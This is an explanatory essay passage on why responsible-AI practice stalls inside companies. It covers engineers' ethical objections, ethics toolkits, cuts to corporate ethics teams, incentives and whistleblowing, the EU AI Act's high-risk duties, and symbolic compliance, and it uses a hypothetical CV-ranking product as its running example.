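For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had faced at work, whether or not these involved AI, and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common concern (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). An objection was harder to resolve the more of the business it threatened:

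| What the engineer questioned | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a mistake in the data |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance | The client rejected a fix, the manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit |
| A product | Telecoms equipment that the engineer suspected was for surveillance | The engineer felt powerless and did less work |
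| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in objecting, since it meant asking the founders to close the company |

Some engineers did succeed. One told a manager he would rather be fired than release a rushed update to hospital software, and management reconsidered. Another persuaded his managers to drop a system that would identify people by their faces in favour of one that only checks whether two photographs show the same person. His most effective argument was that the team was too short-staffed to build the face-identification system.

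Whether engineers could risk objecting often depended on their lives outside work. Objecting was harder for people with children or medical conditions, and for immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs. One engineer could leave because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. A friendly boss could also make it harder to complain. Several people described anxiety or depression after raising a concern. A company that relies on individual courage will therefore hear mostly from employees with savings. It may not hear from an engineer who notices that the CV model penalises carers if she is a carer herself and cannot risk losing her job.

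These are the engineers' own accounts, and they volunteered because they had a concern, so the survey cannot show how common such conflicts are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security system that watches citizens. Some of them may fear for their jobs, while others may think such a system is justified.

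Engineers may also have more power than they realise. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) draws on interviews with 40 developers, who had some authority to intervene but often did not recognise how many ethical decisions they were making. The engineer who decides which CVs to train on may not need anyone's permission to choose better ones, but she has to notice that the choice matters, and a good tool could help her do that.

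### Toolkits for one engineer at a desk

If engineers mostly lack power, a toolkit should help them deal with the people who have it. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen from 57 candidates to cover a range of types. Many describe ethics as a social problem that calls for people from different backgrounds, but set out technical tasks for an individual engineer. Few give any advice on how to involve other people or handle disagreements with managers.

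A toolkit of this kind could show the data scientist on the CV team that women are shortlisted at two thirds of the rate for men, but it would not help her if the product manager refused to delay Monday's launch.

Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits cover the non-technical work, help people without technical training take part, and treat ethics as a matter for collective action. A toolkit could, for instance, include a template for several employees to raise a concern together. One engineer in Widder's study thought managers take a threat to resign more seriously when it comes from a large group.

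The critics know these tools well, since Madaio also led the research on fairness checklists. But they studied what toolkits contain, not what happened when teams used them. It is reasonable for a software library not to cover office politics, provided that someone in the company deals with it.

### Cuts to ethics teams

Several large companies have closed or reduced the teams that were supposed to provide this support.

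| Year | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Google | Both leaders of its ethical AI team left, Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021 |
| 2022 | Twitter | The company laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team |
| 2023 | Microsoft | The company laid off its ethics and society team |
| 2023 | Meta | The company broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to generative AI |
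| 2024 | OpenAI | The company dissolved its team for controlling superintelligent systems, less than a year after announcing it |
| 2025 | Meta | The company cut jobs in its risk organisation |
| 2026 | OpenAI | The company disbanded its small mission alignment team and reassigned its members |

Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Gebru said the company had fired her, and *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) also describes it as a firing. The same paper reports that Microsoft defended its decision by saying that staff had moved from the central team into the product teams.

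A company can close an ethics team without doing less work on responsible AI. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, about a third of them full-time, and its reviews of products have multiplied since. The closures are better evidence that these jobs are insecure than that companies are doing less. An ethics team whose job is to object to products depends on the support of the executives who want to sell them.

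Startups often have no such team to cut. Deng and colleagues found that people in small companies understood why they should test for bias but had little time for it because their companies were struggling to survive. An engineer in Widder's study recalled a former employer that sold users' data to advertisers while looking for new revenue. Investors also push startups to grow so quickly that they can become very large before they develop proper procedures, as Metcalf and colleagues observe. A company may consider ethics only once it is confident that it will survive, and by then customers may depend on the product.

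A startup does have the advantage that an engineer can often speak directly to the founder. It also has more to gain from free tools because it cannot afford specialists.

### The case for better tools

Tools can reduce the authority an engineer needs. If comparing the results for men and women takes two weeks, she has to ask her manager for the time, but she may not have to ask anybody if a toolkit lets her do it in an afternoon. Practitioners in the recent studies praise the toolkits for this reason, since they once had to write such tests from scratch.

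Tools also produce evidence that can change an organisation. In several companies that Rakova and colleagues studied, management created a full-time responsible AI team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were close to release. One employee sent screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to influential colleagues. The volunteers had no formal power, but managers could not easily ignore their findings. A written standard can help in a similar way. Practitioners in Madaio's workshops wanted a checklist so that raising fairness would seem less like a personal complaint.

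Tools have spread since 2023, which further weakens the claim that companies will never use them. Some developers now test for fairness out of habit, although Deng and colleagues note that this happens especially where employers support learning and using the toolkits.

Organisational support alone can also fail. Nahar and colleagues observed a governance team that data scientists mostly ignored, whereas the researchers' "sticky stories" did engage practitioners. The governance team may have lacked real authority, since one developer said she would use the templates only if the company made them compulsory.

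Both views are therefore partly right, and the best experiment so far suggests that tools and organisational changes work better together. In that experiment, by Cowgill, engineers responded more strongly to incentives when they also had better data. Most of the evidence for the organisational view comes from interviews, which can explain how a launch date takes priority over a fairness test but cannot measure how much fairer products would be if engineers had more power.

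### Training, champions and ethicists

Training is the easiest remedy for companies to introduce. It could stop engineers from misreading fairness metrics. Deng and colleagues report many proposals to teach the subject at university, such as in courses on software requirements. Practitioners also learn on the job from mentors and colleagues. But taking a course does not give engineers time to apply what they learn.

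Research on workplace diversity suggests that training works better when somebody is responsible for the result. In 2006, the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared programmes at 708 American workplaces over about three decades. Diversity training did little by itself to bring more women and minorities into management. Giving a committee or a member of staff responsibility for progress did more, and made training more effective.

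Programmes were not assigned at random, so employers who appointed someone may have cared more to begin with. The experiment described earlier, with 3,266 managers, found no evidence that accountability narrowed racial gaps in performance ratings. Making someone responsible probably helps only if that person can change something.

Some companies appoint champions, ordinary team members who also promote responsible AI. A champion knows the product and costs less than a specialist. But champions who aren't given time for the role end up in the same position as the volunteers in Rakova's study. The CV company could give its champion half a day a week, count the work in her annual review and train a deputy so that the work continues when she changes jobs.

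An embedded ethicist works inside the product team, so she can question the ranking while it is still a rough design, when a central team might not yet have heard of it. The risk is that her boss is also responsible for the launch. The company could reduce this risk by letting someone outside the product group decide her pay and promotion. Researchers have not yet compared the products of companies that use embedded ethicists with those of companies that rely on a central team.

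### Bonuses, reporting and customers

Ethics staff often ask for a fairness target, but it can be too small a part of a manager's bonus to change her decision. Suppose the product manager of the CV feature can earn £9,000 for launching by June and £1,000 for passing the fairness test. In May the model fails the test, and retraining it would take until August. She would earn £9,000 by launching the unfair model on time and only £1,000 by delaying the launch to fix it.

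The company could instead pay the bonus only for a model that passes and deduct £1,000 for each month of delay. Fixing the model would then earn her £8,000, and launching the unfair one would earn nothing. Someone else would have to choose the metric and the threshold, because the bonus would also give her a reason to prefer an easy test.

Employees who find a problem need a safe way to report it. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to stop an AI system, from board members to individual employees with whistleblower protection. Few companies would let any employee stop a product permanently. A more realistic rule might let any engineer pause a release for a few days until a reviewer outside the product team replies in writing.

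Companies can also let people refuse work. One engineer in Widder's study worked at a company where nobody had to take part in military projects. Rob Howard, a software developer, told IT Brew that many organisations will move employees off projects they object to. Letting engineers refuse protects them but does little for the public if a colleague then finishes the work.

The law offers some protection too. The EU's whistleblower rules cover people who report breaches of the AI Act, and California's SB 53 protects certain staff at developers of the most advanced models. Neither would protect an engineer in Texas who reported a problem with the CV feature, although other employment laws might. Even if the report is anonymous, colleagues in a team of five may guess who made it.

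Customers can sometimes persuade managers when employees cannot. Deng and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 and 2025 in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it. An employer buying the CV feature may face a discrimination claim, so it has reason to ask for shortlisting rates by sex and age. A product manager will notice a sale lost over a missing fairness test sooner than an engineer's complaint. Customer pressure works less well against harms to applicants that employers do not mind, because the employers are the customers.

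### The AI Act's deadlines and duties

A legal duty can help an engineer because she no longer has to argue that fairness is good for business. Practitioners in many of the studies say they cite regulation to win support, and companies have hired staff and written policies before a law took effect.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed them because the technical standards companies need were not ready, but the delay also gives managers a reason to put off the work.

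Most of the duties on high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. If the CV company sells its feature in the EU, its engineers will have to do much of the following:

| Duty | Work for the CV team |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify likely harms and misuse, and test against measures and thresholds that the team set in advance |
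| Data governance | Check the training data for gaps and bias, and correct what the team finds |
| Technical documentation | Record the design, data and test results before sale, and keep the record up to date |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically, so that people can trace a problem later |
| Instructions for users | Tell employers how accurate the ranking is, what its limits are and what could go wrong |
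| Human oversight | Design a screen on which a recruiter can understand, ignore or overrule the ranking |
| Accuracy and security | Keep results reliable, and resist tricks such as hidden text in a CV |
| Monitoring after sale | Collect data on how the system performs, and report serious incidents |

The Act makes the provider, not individual engineers, liable for these duties. A provider that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The provider must also have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. That should make someone responsible for each task, which most ethical guidance does not do.

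The Act also has gaps. It requires providers to look for bias but sets no limit on how large a gap between men and women can be. Providers of hiring software normally check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. Systems on sale before the deadline are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The CV company could therefore avoid the duties at first by launching in November 2027, but the exemption would probably not last long if the company often retrained and redesigned its product.

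### When compliance changes nothing

A company can meet a legal duty on paper without treating anyone more fairly. Symbolic compliance means adopting the forms of a rule, such as committees and paperwork, without changing the practice that the rule was meant to change. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how this happened with American laws against discrimination at work, roughly as follows:

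1. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply.
2. Employers created visible signs of effort, such as written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices.
3. Personnel managers promoted these measures, and other companies copied them.
4. Courts began to treat the measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.
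5. Having the measures then became much of what compliance meant, and employers had less reason to go further.

In a study of about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues (2011) found that judges had grown more willing to defer to organisations' formal compliance measures. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy, where companies could show regulators their privacy officers, training and impact assessments while their products kept collecting as much data as before. Deng and colleagues suggest that the same thing may already be happening in responsible AI.

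This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Ali and colleagues distinguish between a company that ignores its own policy and one that follows a policy that does not achieve its purpose. The CV team might complete every required document conscientiously and still sell a ranking that hurts carers, because none of the documents has a question about career breaks.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit comparing the results by sex and by race. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' results, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used such a tool, but outsiders could not tell, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers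 them.

Regulators could guard against symbolic compliance by testing the product as well as reading its documentation. An inspector could run 500 pairs of CVs, identical except for a career break, through the ranking system and compare the results with what the company had reported. The AI Act gives authorities access to a provider's documentation and data, and in some cases to its source code, but they will need their own engineers to use that access.

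Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. For the CV feature, the company might have to show which harms it identified, what it changed in response and who decided to accept the remaining harms. Courts could likewise refuse to give an employer credit for a complaint procedure until the employer shows that complaints have led to corrections.

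When lawmakers are confident that a practice is harmful, they can ban it. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If the CV company wanted to judge candidates' emotions from video interviews, documenting the system would not make it legal. Banning all systems that rank CVs would go too far, though, because a well-designed one could treat applicants more fairly than the recruiters do now.
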